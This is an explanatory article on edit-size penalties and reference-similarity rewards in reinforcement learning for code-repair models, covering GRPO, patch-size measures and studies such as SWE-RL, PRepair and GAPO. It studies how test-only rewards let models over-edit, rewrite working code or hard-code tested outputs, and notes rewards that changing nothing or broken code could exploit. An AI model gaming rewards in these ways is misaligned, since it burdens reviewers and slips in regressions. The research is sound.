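# Diff-size and edit-distance penalties in rewards for code reinforcement learning

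## Why code rewards came to include patch size

Diff-size and edit-distance penalties lower a model's reward as its changes to existing code grow. Researchers use them when training language models to repair or edit code with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A diff is the list of lines that differ between two versions of a program, and programmers call it a patch when they use it to turn the old version into the new one. For code, the score has usually come from running tests. During 2026, several groups found that models trained only on test results rewrite a lot of code that already worked, so they added patch size to the reward.

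### Repair tasks and the test reward

A code repair task consists of faulty starting code, tests that the code fails, and a reference patch, which is a known correct change. The model receives the starting code, usually with a description of what the code should do, and has to produce a corrected version. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 solved Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public benchmark, planted one or two small bugs in each solution, and kept the result only if it now failed the original tests. The reference patch undoes the planted bugs and never touches more than two lines. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects, has harder tasks, and its reference patches are the fixes that developers wrote.

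The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and one sampled attempt at a task is a rollout. After each rollout, the trainer runs the tests on the resulting program. The test reward is the part of the score that depends on that run. In the simplest case, it is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Earlier systems refined this reward. RLTF traced a failure to particular lines, and StepCoder masked code that the tests never executed, but Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) point out in *CROCODIL* that both still built their rewards around correctness.

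Pass-or-fail scoring gives a model the same credit for a targeted fix as for regenerating the whole program or hard-coding the outputs that the tests check, as Chai and colleagues (2026) note in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. It also gives a patch that repairs one bug out of three the same score of zero as a patch that repairs none.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of the work on edit penalties uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems. PPO, an older method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, and uses that estimate to distinguish good rollouts from ordinary ones. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with other rollouts for the same task.

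Suppose the trainer samples eight rollouts for one repair task and six of them pass the tests. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.25 for each passing rollout and −0.75 for each failing one. Many versions then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

That gives each pass an advantage of roughly +0.58 and each failure one of −1.73. The trainer applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, raising the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowering it in the others. To prevent large policy changes, the trainer clips how much the objective can gain from shifting a token's probability and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It then samples fresh rollouts from the updated policy and repeats. Group sizes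 vary a lot. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question, while Zhu and colleagues used 16 in their main code-repair runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional and disputed. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, because their rewards have a small standard deviation. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and a separate one by response length. Zhu and colleagues also subtract only the group mean.

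For pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its direction. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update for one task always points from the average failing rollout toward the average passing one. Its length scales with the standard deviation if the division is used and with the square of the standard deviation if it is not. When all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and the task contributes nothing. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

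### Over-editing

Two patches can pass the same tests and differ greatly in size. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a BigCodeBench function with an off-by-one error. Changing one line fixes it. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, with code to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both versions pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 leading models. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

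Over-editing means changing more code than the task requires while still passing the tests. The definition excludes rewrites that fail the tests because any test-based reward already penalizes them.

A long patch is weaker evidence of over-editing than it looks, at least for work on whole codebases. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by coding agents, which are systems where a model reads files, runs commands and edits over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had. Of the extra edits, 61% were in test files and 13% in documentation, so most were harmless or even welcome. Without test files, the ratio falls to 1.09. Goel and colleagues also reverted each block of changed code on its own and reran the tests, which still passed for 11% of the blocks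 on average. The SWE-bench Verified result does not hold everywhere. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, code made up 58% of the extra edits. The evidence of over-editing is clearest in function-level repair, where the tasks are small and the minimal fix is known in advance.

### What training on tests alone did to patches

The 60-line patch came from a finished product, so it doesn't show where the tendency to make large edits began. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for that tendency in training. They prompted a model to plant bugs in working programs, which gave them 10,242 broken programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Then they ran GRPO with a reward only for correctness.

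Pass rates and edit sizes both rose during training. Ke and colleagues measured edit cost as the number of line edits divided by the number of lines in the broken program, and it climbed past 0.6. For a 20-line function, that is more than 12 line edits. They also compared the models before and after this training on separate repair problems. The last two columns of the table count only repairs that pass and change no more lines than the reference patch.

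| Language and model size (parameters) | Passes tests, before | Passes tests, after | Passes with a minimal edit, before | Passes with a minimal edit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3 billion | 53.8% | 80.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Python, 7 billion | 86.3% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 47.4% |
| Verilog, 3 billion | 45.9% | 47.9% | 34.1% | 18.6% |
| Verilog, 7 billion | 57.4% | 68.4% | 36.7% | 8.5% |

The change was starkest in the larger Verilog model, where the share of passing repairs that were minimal fell from almost two thirds before training to about one in eight afterwards. It was mildest in the smaller Python model, whose rate of minimal repairs held steady while its pass rate rose by 27 points, so the net gain came almost entirely from repairs larger than they needed to be. Reformatting does not explain these numbers, because Ke and colleagues stripped comments and layout from the Python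 programs, and non-semantic characters from the Verilog, before measuring.

In one of their cases, a function should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, but the broken version rounds halves the wrong way. Swapping two function calls, on two lines, fixes it. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole function with a shorter one, which rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and no longer handles an empty string.

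A later study, *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), also found that edits grew on the training tasks. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on single-line bugs with a test reward, and the model's average edit went from 3.94 lines to 8.28. The share of correct programs that the model left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5%. On 1,205 held-out tasks, however, the trained model edited slightly fewer lines than the untrained one (13.8 against 15.3), and a 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Training still made edits less targeted at every model size. Edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed, fell from 35.8% to 30.0% for the smallest model. Zhu and colleagues also tried a correctness-only reward and got working but bulky patches.

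### Why the test reward allows it

In the earlier group of eight rollouts with six passes, one passing rollout might change a single line while another replaces the whole function. Both have a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58, so training makes both kinds of patch more likely. Neither version of the division step favors the patch that reused the old code, because each gives every passing rollout in the group the same advantage. If all eight rollouts pass, the policy gets no signal, even if the patches range from one line to sixty.

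Adding patch size to the reward breaks these ties. It also makes dividing by the standard deviation matter much more. Once every rollout passes, the rewards differ only because of patch size, and dividing by their small standard deviation scales even slight differences up to unit variance.

A reward that ignores patch size leaves edits free to grow, but why they do grow is less clear. Ke and colleagues suggest that the model makes large changes to "hit" a correct solution without locating the fault, which would make sense if rewrites passed more often than local fixes. But when Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 repairs per task from two untrained models, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass (correlations of 0.13 and 0.14). The relationship may change during training, and in their own run edit size and pass rate rose and fell together for the first 150 steps.

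### Reasons to want small patches

The most common argument is review effort, because someone has to read every changed line before accepting it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. Where a majority had a preference, the patch with less excess editing was easier to review about 95% of the time. Larger patches also carry regressions that the tests miss. Goel and colleagues ran extra inputs through unnecessary code blocks that agents had added on SWE-bench Verified. Every patch had passed, but 89% of those blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising or swallowing an exception. The third argument is speed. A serving system can copy a stretch of the old code as a draft and have the model check it all at once, which is much faster than producing it token by token, but only where the new code matches the old. In Ke and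 colleagues' measurements on Verilog, correctness-only training reduced the model's speed from 24.3 to 15.9 tokens per second. On Python, speed fell only from 29.7 to 28.2.

Asking for small patches in the prompt is the simplest remedy, but the results have been mixed. Zhu and colleagues added a clause telling models to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 model settings, it cut excess edit distance, the amount of change beyond the reference patch, from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 points. But a similar instruction from Ke and colleagues lowered GPT-4's pass rate on Verilog from 69.5% to 56.0%, and Zhong and colleagues, working on Rust code, found that prompting did not consistently make edits smaller. Chai and colleagues told all nine models in their main comparison to edit minimally, but GPT-5.1-Codex, which passed 76% of the tasks, had an edit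 precision of only about 40%. Ke, Zhu and Zhong and their colleagues each went on to include edit size in the reward.

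## How the size of a code change is measured

A reward that penalizes patch size needs a numerical measure of it, and work on code repair uses several. Some count characters, tokens or lines, some divide by the length of the code, and some compare the result with the reference patch. The choice of measure can change which of two models appears to make smaller changes. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. DeepSeek-V3's passing repairs changed slightly fewer lines on average than Qwen3-Max's (6.7 against 6.8), but their average character edit distance was about 50% larger (158 against 104). Each average covers only the bugs that the model fixed, so the two sets of bugs differ somewhat.

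### Lines, tokens and characters

The simplest measure is the number of changed lines, which is the number of lines added plus the number deleted in a diff. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of characters, tokens or lines into another. Tokens here are the units of the programming language, such as keywords, names, operators and brackets, not the word pieces that a language model outputs. A diff records a rewritten line as one deletion and one addition, so rewriting one line counts as two changed lines but gives a line edit distance of one.

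Take a function that should try an operation up to `limit` times:

```python
def retry(call, limit):
    for n in range(limit + 1):
        if call():
            return True
    return False
```

The loop runs once too often. The reference patch replaces `range(limit + 1)` with `range(limit)`. Another patch makes the same fix and also renames the loop variable `n` to `retry_attempt_number`. A further patch makes the fix, leaves the name alone and adds a guard at the top of the function:

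```python
    if limit <= 0:
        return False
```

The guard is redundant because the corrected loop never runs when the limit is zero or less, so the function returns `False` anyway. All three patches would pass the same tests.

| Measure | Fix only | Fix and rename | Fix and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines (added + deleted) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Line edit distance | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Token edit distance | 2 | 3 | 9 |
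| Character edit distance | 4 | 23 | 44 |
| Line edit distance ÷ lines in the starting code | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Token edit distance ÷ tokens in the longer version | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1) | 10 | 48 | 180 |
| Syntax-tree nodes removed, inserted or relabeled | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The character counts include spaces and line breaks. The token counts leave out indentation but include the signature line, so the starting code has 27 tokens.

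The rename adds 19 to the character edit distance, because the new name has 20 letters and one of them is the old `n`, but it adds only 1 to the token edit distance. It adds nothing to the line edit distance, because the fix had already changed that line. If the variable had appeared on a different line, the line edit distance would have doubled.

Character distance exaggerates changes to long identifiers, which is why Zhu and colleagues chose tokens. Line distance counts a one-character edit the same as replacing the whole line, but it matches what a reviewer sees in a diff, where one changed character marks the whole line.

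None of these distances has an operation for moving code, so a line moved past several others counts as a deletion and an insertion, the same as rewriting two lines.

### Formatting and comments

Raw distances also increase with changes that don't affect the program's behavior. Splitting a long function call over four lines counts as five changed lines, one deleted and four added, even though every token stays the same. Most groups therefore normalize both versions before comparing them. Zhong and colleagues run both through rustfmt, the standard Rust formatter, and then strip comments and blank lines. Yang and colleagues normalize whitespace and remove comments. Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting differences before splitting the code into tokens.

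If comments are stripped before the distance is computed, a model can delete or reword every comment in a function without penalty, but the reviewer still has to read those lines in the diff. Yang and colleagues show a case from Defects4J in which a loop uses `break` where it should use `continue`. The fix is one token, or eight characters. An off-the-shelf model rewrote the condition, moved a statement into a branch and altered the comment beside it, and the result failed the tests. A distance computed after stripping comments would count the first two changes but not the comment edit.

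### Dividing by the length of the code

A ten-token edit changes a larger share of a three-line function than of a 200-line one, so several groups divide the size of an edit by the length of the code. Ke and colleagues define edit cost as the number of line edits divided by the number of lines in the broken program. Zhu and colleagues divide the token edit distance by the token count of the longer version, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 1. Edit cost has no such limit, and expanding a 10-line function to 40 lines gives an edit cost of at least 3.

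Dividing the edit distance by the function's length makes edits to short functions look large. The shortest function in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark has 32 tokens and the longest has 364. Changing one token therefore gives a distance of 0.031 in the shortest and 0.003 in the longest, even though a reviewer would find the two edits about equally easy to check.

Ke and colleagues raise a related objection to their own ratio. It gives the same edit cost to changing 1 line out of 3 and 10 lines out of 30, but the larger patch is probably more work for whoever maintains the code. They leave the search for a better function to future work.

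Zhong and colleagues compare models without using code length. For each task, they rescale the models' character edit distances so that the smallest in the pool is 0 and the largest is 1. This stops tasks that need big edits from dominating the average, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the pool. On code written by Qwen3.5, Olmo3 7B scored 0.64 in a pool of five models and 0.54 in a pool of seven on almost the same tasks, presumably because the added models included another version of Olmo3 that also made large edits. The score is undefined on tasks where every model's edit has the same size.

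For training, Zhong and colleagues use a product instead:

size = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

The character count is meant to show how much text changed, and the line count how many places the model touched. Nineteen changed characters on one line give (19 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 40, while nineteen one-character changes on 19 different lines give (19 + 1) × (19 + 1) = 400. An unchanged function gets 1. Because some tasks need more work, this product is compared with the same product for the developer's own edit. The formula still counts characters, so long names still increase the measured size. In the `retry` example, the rename alone raises it from 10 to 48.

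Zhong and colleagues also report character and line distances side by side, and the two usually agree except in some close comparisons. For example, they compared Olmo3 7B's edits to Qwen3.5's code on tasks it solved both with its ordinary prompt and with a strict instruction to edit minimally. The strict prompt made edits slightly larger by normalized character distance (0.45 against 0.43) but slightly smaller by normalized line distance (0.41 against 0.43).

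### Comparing with the reference patch

Some tasks need large edits, and a good measure should not count the necessary part against the model. Zhu and colleagues subtract it. If C is the corrupted program, G the reference repair, M the model's repair and d the token edit distance divided by the longer version's token count, then

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

In the `retry` example, the reference patch has an excess of 0 by definition. The patch with the rename has an excess of 0.04, and the patch with the guard has 0.21.

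In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, subtracting d(G, C) makes little difference. The average function has 110 tokens, and half of the reference patches change a single token. d(G, C) averages 0.017, so a large excess is almost entirely due to the size of the model's patch. The subtraction would matter much more on tasks where the correct change is large.

Excess edit distance can also be negative, since a developer's or benchmark's known fix is not always the shortest one. One model that Zhu and colleagues trained changed fewer tokens than the reference in 21.3% of its correct repairs to kinds of bug it had not seen in training. The measure does not depend on where the edits are, so a passing patch that changes as many tokens as the reference, but in a different part of the function, has an excess of about zero. Edit precision, which Chai and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues use, is stricter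 here because it depends on which lines the model changed.

*Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of automated code revision tools, uses a ratio instead of a difference. Its relative edit error is the number of tokens the model edited minus the number the developer edited, divided by the number the developer edited. Suppose the reference changes one token in a 100-token function and the model changes ten. The excess is 0.09 and the relative error is 9. If the reference changes ten tokens and the model 19, the excess is still 0.09, but the relative error falls to 0.9. The ratio therefore penalizes extra edits more heavily when the reference patch is tiny, as it is in most function-level repair tasks.

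Ke and colleagues' metric, fix_p@k, counts a repair as successful only if it passes all the tests and its edit cost is at most p times that of the reference patch. With p = 1, the threshold used for the minimal-edit columns in the earlier table, the model may change no more lines than the reference does. With p = 2, it may change up to twice as many. The metric divides both edit costs by the length of the same broken program, so the length cancels out. The problem of 1 line in 3 versus 10 lines in 30 therefore doesn't arise in quite the same form, although at p = 2 a ten-line reference still allows 20 changed lines, while a one-line reference allows two.

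The k is the number of attempts. If c of n sampled repairs succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ke and colleagues sample 20 repairs per task. If eight of them meet the standard, the score for that task is 0.40 at k = 1 and 0.95 at k = 5.

Raising p, which allows more edits relative to the reference, shows how far the passing repairs are from minimal. On Verilog, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% at p = 1, 42.9% at p = 1.5 and 49.0% at p = 2. After training on correctness alone, it scored 8.5%, 12.9% and 23.9%. About two thirds of the trained model's passing repairs were too large even at p = 2, which allows twice the reference's edits. GPT-4, which was not told to edit minimally, passed more than two thirds of the Verilog tasks but stayed within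 twice the reference's edits on only 5.8%.

On Python, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 60.7% to 61.6% between p = 1 and p = 1.5, then to 71.5% at p = 2. The metric is coarse for short reference patches because line counts are whole numbers. With a one-line reference, p = 1.5 allows no more lines than p = 1.

An advantage of fix_p@k is that it counts failed repairs. Average edit distance usually covers only passing repairs, so a model that solves a few easy tasks with tiny edits can look better than one that solves most of the tasks. The negative excess distances above come from such a model, which passed only 45.8% of the tasks in that test. Comparing distances only on tasks that both models solved is fairer, and Zhong et al. and Zhu et al. each report some results this way.

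### Structure, complexity and test coverage

Other measures compare program structure. A parser turns code into a syntax tree, whose nodes are constructs such as loops, comparisons and names, and a tree difference counts the changes between two trees. Indentation and line breaks have little effect on the result because parsing removes most of them. In the `retry` example, the fix removes three nodes (the addition, its operator and the constant 1) and the rename relabels one.

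Zhu and colleagues computed excess distance from syntax trees, using a tool called DiffSitter, and from raw line edits. Over 1,123 correct repairs by four trained models, each version had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the token version, where 1 would mean identical ordering. All three versions ranked the four models in the same order. For small Python repairs, the choice of unit therefore seems to matter less than the table above might suggest. The Java results from Yang and colleagues are a reason to check before extending this conclusion to larger files.

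Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. It rises with each branch or loop, and rises more when one is nested inside another. Zhu and colleagues calculate added cognitive complexity as the score of the model's repair minus the score of the reference repair. In the `retry` example, the rename adds nothing and the guard adds 1.

Added complexity can distinguish patches with similar edit distances. With the ordinary prompt, the reasoning versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus both had an average excess edit distance of about 0.145, but Gemini's repairs added ten times as much complexity (0.50 against 0.05). However, a model could rename every variable and replace every formula in a function without adding any branches, and the added complexity would be zero.

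Zhu and colleagues also tried CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between programs that relies heavily on shared runs of tokens. In one pair of passing repairs, o4-mini made the smaller patch but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated GPT-4.1's repair as more minimal because scattered renames break up many runs of tokens, whereas rewriting a statement can leave long runs around it intact. CodeBLEU sometimes even rated a model's patch as smaller than the exact reversal of the planted bug.

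An earlier measure, ExcessCode, uses the tests instead. It is the fraction of changed lines that the tests never execute. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) used it to score passing solutions to 105 handwritten Python editing problems. The tests execute every line of the reference solution, so a changed line that no test reaches is a fair sign that the task didn't need it. If no test calls `retry` with a limit of zero, the guard's `return False` never runs and counts as excess.

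ExcessCode misses unnecessary changes that the tests execute. A model could rewrite a working loop from scratch and still score zero if the tests run through the new loop. The published scores are also noisy. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.47 (standard error 0.34) with detailed instructions and 0.00 with brief ones. These figures are probably percentages, since some models score above 1. The code that Cassano and colleagues print for the metric also appears to divide by every line in the comparison of the two versions, including unchanged lines, which would make the scores lower than the definition implies.

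### Agreement with human reviewers

Two groups have tested whether any of these numbers tracks what reviewers care about. Zhu and colleagues had three developers with five to ten years of experience compare 100 pairs of patches. For each pair, the developers chose which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. They didn't know which models had written the patches or how the metrics scored them.

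| Question | Majority agrees with excess edit distance | Majority agrees with added cognitive complexity | All three developers gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to review | 94.8% | 72.7% | 77 of 100 pairs |
| More faithful to the original | 96.9% | 69.2% | 89 of 100 pairs |

The agreement figures leave out pairs where the developers tied or reached no majority. For complexity, they also leave out pairs where both patches had the same score. With two options, chance would give about 50% agreement, so complexity is a much weaker guide than excess edit distance.

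This is good evidence that the distance ranks two patches in the right order. It is weaker evidence about the size of the difference between them, which an edit penalty depends on too, because nobody asked the developers whether a patch with twice the excess takes twice as long to review. The study was also small, and the developers were acquaintances of the researchers.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 Java bugs from Defects4J. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science saw two passing patches for each bug and had to pick the more reasonable one. Their instructions were to prefer patches that avoid unnecessary changes. Yang and colleagues then scored how well each measure predicted each annotator's choices, using macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. On randomly chosen pairs, character edit distance scored 0.84 to 0.95 and the share of lines kept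 from the original scored 0.85 to 0.96. The number of changed lines scored only 0.69 to 0.79, and the number of changed tokens 0.64 to 0.72.

A second round included only pairs where a measure and at least one of the simple size counts favored different patches. Character distance still scored 0.85 to 0.93, while the line and token counts fell to between 0.45 and 0.53. Part of that gap comes from selecting only disputed cases and giving each measure its own set of pairs.

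The poor result for tokens seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, probably because the two groups counted different things. Yang and colleagues add up the added and deleted tokens in a diff. For all five models they tested off the shelf, this gives nine or ten tokens per changed line and only about two characters of edit distance per token. Those ratios would make sense if the count included every token on a changed line, including those the model had not altered. A token edit distance counts only the tokens that differ.

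Zhu and colleagues also checked whether high excess edit distance indicates over-editing. One annotator examined 100 such repairs, all passing, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator found clearly unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes that were longer than the reference in 17. The other four were unclear. Of the 96 clear cases, 82.3% had unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%).

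So roughly one in six of these high-excess repairs were legitimate fixes. An edit penalty would still penalize them, because the formula doesn't distinguish a longer but reasonable fix from a needless rewrite. Yang and colleagues report the same weakness in their own training method, which gives too little credit to equivalent rewrites because each training example has only one reference fix.

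## Rewards for matching a reference patch

Some training rewards score a patch by how closely it resembles the developer's reference patch, whether or not it works. An edit penalty instead depends on how much the model's code differs from the starting code. Excess edit distance is still a measure of size, because it uses the reference patch only to estimate how much change the task needed.

Zhong and colleagues call the size term in their reward a "similarity reward", but it penalizes large edits and gives no extra credit for making the same changes as the developer.

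### The SWE-RL reward

Facebook Research's *SWE-RL* (2025) is a clear example of a likeness reward. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on pull requests, the changes that developers submit to open-source projects. Each pull request supplies the old code and the developer's patch. The model reasons about the problem, then writes search-and-replace blocks, which pair a piece of existing code with its replacement. A program scores the output in three steps:

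1. It checks the format. Malformed output earns −1, which is worse than any well-formed patch can score.
2. It applies the blocks to the old files and computes the diff between the old and new versions. It does the same for the developer's version.
3. It compares the two diffs as text. The result, a number from 0 to 1, is the reward.

The comparison uses a matching tool from Python's *difflib*, a standard library module. The tool finds the longest run that two sequences share, then repeats the search in the pieces to the left and right of that run. If M is the number of matched elements and T is the total number of elements in both sequences, then

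similarity = 2M / T

A patch identical to the developer's scores 1, as in a toy example from Facebook Research where both add the same type hints to a function. Comparing diffs instead of whole files matters because most of a file usually stays the same, so a model could score close to 1 on a whole-file comparison by returning the old file unchanged.

A likeness reward compares the text of an attempt with the reference patch, so the trainer never runs the project's tests. Running them would require a working copy of every repository, with its dependencies installed, and tests that detect the bug. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to judge attempts without running the code, partly because pass-or-fail feedback is coarse. A text comparison takes less compute and works for any pull request.

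The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. For that score, the Meta team generated 500 candidate patches per problem and used model-written tests to help choose one. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%.

A simpler comparison shows the effect of the reward more directly. The team gave each model the files that needed changing and took one patch per problem, without using tests to choose it.

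| Model | Well-formed output | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, before this training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, graded similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. It accounts for most of the improvement over the original model, which rarely produced a usable patch. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the graded reward did about five points better and the exact-match reward did no better. The average score under the exact-match reward was still near zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for the model to reproduce one exactly.

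The training also improved results on other kinds of tasks, although better formatting explains part of the gain. On a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7% when answers had to follow the required format. With more lenient marking, it rose only from 70.9% to 73.7%.

### Three correct patches

The Meta team acknowledged that text similarity is not the same as equivalent behavior, and that their reward may discourage the model from finding other valid fixes. A version of `retry` with a `while` loop shows the problem:

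```python
def retry(call, limit):
    tries = 0
    while tries <= limit:
        if call():
            return True
        tries += 1
    return False
```

The loop again runs once too often. The reference patch changes `<=` to `<`. An equally short fix leaves that line alone and changes `tries = 0` to `tries = 1`. A third patch replaces the whole body:

```python
def retry(call, limit):
    remaining = limit
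    succeeded = False
    while remaining > 0 and not succeeded:
        succeeded = bool(call())
        remaining -= 1
    return succeeded
```

All three are correct for any whole-number limit, so a test reward gives each of them 1.

| Measure | Reference patch | Start counting at 1 | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference patch (2M / T) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Line edit distance from the starting code | 1 | 1 | 6 |
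| Line edit distance ÷ lines in the starting code | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The similarity row compares only the tokens on changed lines, with deleted lines before added ones, to keep the arithmetic short. The reference patch has 10 such tokens and the patch that starts at 1 has 6. Their only matching tokens are two occurrences of `tries`, so the similarity is 2 × 2 / (10 + 6) = 0.25. The rewrite has 47 tokens and matches six of the reference's, five of which come from deleting the same `while` line. Swapping the order of the two patches would raise the rewrite's score to 0.25, because *difflib*'s matching can depend on the order. SWE-RL compares characters, and its diffs include unchanged lines around each edit, so its scores would probably be higher than these.

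The likeness reward gives the one-character fix almost as low a score as the rewrite. A size penalty gives the fix the same score as the reference patch and lowers only the rewrite's score.

Rewarding similarity to the reference can also favor broken code. If a patch uses `==` where the reference has `<=`, the function calls nothing unless the limit is zero, but the patch still matches 9 of 10 tokens and scores 0.90. A size penalty doesn't catch this mistake either, because the patch changes only one line, so a test is needed to find it.

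The two approaches also need different data. A likeness reward needs a reference patch for every task but no tests. An edit penalty needs only the starting code, unless it accounts for the size of the reference patch. However, a model could get the best score on the penalty alone by changing nothing, so the penalty must be combined with a test reward or some other check that the task was done.

### Token-level equivalence in aiXapply

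Matching a reference makes more sense when a task has only one right answer. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model for such a task. In their code editor, a large model writes a snippet of changed code, with placeholders for the parts of the file that should stay the same. The small model then merges the snippet into the file and outputs the whole file. The snippet already specifies what to change, so the small model should copy everything else exactly.

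The basic reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the expected file and 0 otherwise. For program code, the comparison splits both files into tokens, drops those that contain only whitespace, and requires the remaining sequences to be identical. For formats such as JSON and YAML, it parses both files and compares the data. Jiang and colleagues note that a rewrite with the same behavior may fail the comparison and that ignoring formatting can hide meaningful changes. A change to Python indentation is probably one such change, since moving `tries += 1` out of the loop in `retry` changes only whitespace but can make the function run forever.

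The model that Jiang and colleagues released trained on a denser reward, which gives partial credit to outputs that aren't equivalent:

reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × patch errors − 0.35 × side effects)

Patch errors are incorrect lines inside the region that the snippet should change, and side effects are unintended changes to lines outside it. One side effect lowers the reward to 0.65, and three lower it to zero. It takes four patch errors to lower the reward to zero.

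The side-effect term resembles an edit penalty because it counts unnecessary changes, but it relies on the reference to determine where changes belong. If this reward scored the `retry` patches, starting the count at 1 would count as one patch error for the unchanged `while` line and one side effect for the changed `tries` line. The correct fix would get 0.40, and the rewrite would get 0.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 19,347 examples built from real commits and tested on 1,637 more, covering 20 languages and file types. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 65.1% to 93.8%, and supervised fine-tuning alone raised it to 94.4%. On 51 files longer than 32,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning did much better than reinforcement learning (84.3% against 64.7%). Reinforcement learning did better on Diff-XYZ, a benchmark where the model has to apply a standard diff instead of a snippet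 (66.4% against 47.9%).

The results don't show that the heavier penalty for side effects reduced them. Side effects made up 36% of the reinforcement-learning model's classified errors and 42% of the supervised model's, but these percentages correspond to 38 side-effect errors for each model, out of 105 and 91 errors respectively.

### Skewed rewards and GAPO

Similarity rewards are common in tools that predict a programmer's next edit, where there is often no test for what the programmer meant to type. *NES* (2025) gives full credit for an exact match and at most half credit for a suggestion that is more than 50% similar to the true edit. *CoT-Edit* (Chen, Yang and Lin, 2026) also uses a fine-grained reward based on diffs. The approach has spread to coding agents too. *SWE-Edit* (2026) uses a normalized match reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model that makes edits for a larger agent.

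Partial credit changes the spread of scores that GRPO has to work with. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *GAPO*, a study by Tencent and several universities, examined this on 51,844 editing tasks recorded from the company's own programmers. The model sees the code, the cursor region and the recent edits, and has to produce the replacement that the programmer actually wrote. The reward is

reward = ½ × (exact match + 1 − edit distance / length of the longer snippet)

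where exact match is 1 or 0. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns less than 0.5. Unlike SWE-RL, this reward compares the resulting code and not the changes. If the region were the whole `retry` function, returning the buggy code untouched would earn 0.496, because it is one character away from the reference. Starting the count at 1 would earn 0.493, since that version is two characters away. Both scores are far below the 1 for an exact match, but the small difference between them favors the bug.

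Zhang and colleagues sampled rollouts from a 14-billion-parameter model before training. Each task's rewards were roughly normally distributed for 68.4% of tasks and skewed by a few unusually high or low scores for about 30%. (Their text gives the skewed share as 19.9%, but their chart shows 15.5% skewed toward low scores and 14.4% toward high ones, which is consistent with the other categories.) When a task's rewards are skewed, the outliers pull the mean away from most of the rewards, and the mean determines which rollouts GRPO encourages.

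Their method, Group Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), replaces the mean with a value Q. It sorts the group's rewards, finds the narrowest interval that contains at least half of them, and takes the median of the rewards in that interval. The advantage becomes

advantage = (reward − Q) / √(Σ(reward − Q)² / (G − 1))

where G is the number of rollouts in the group and the sum runs over all of them.

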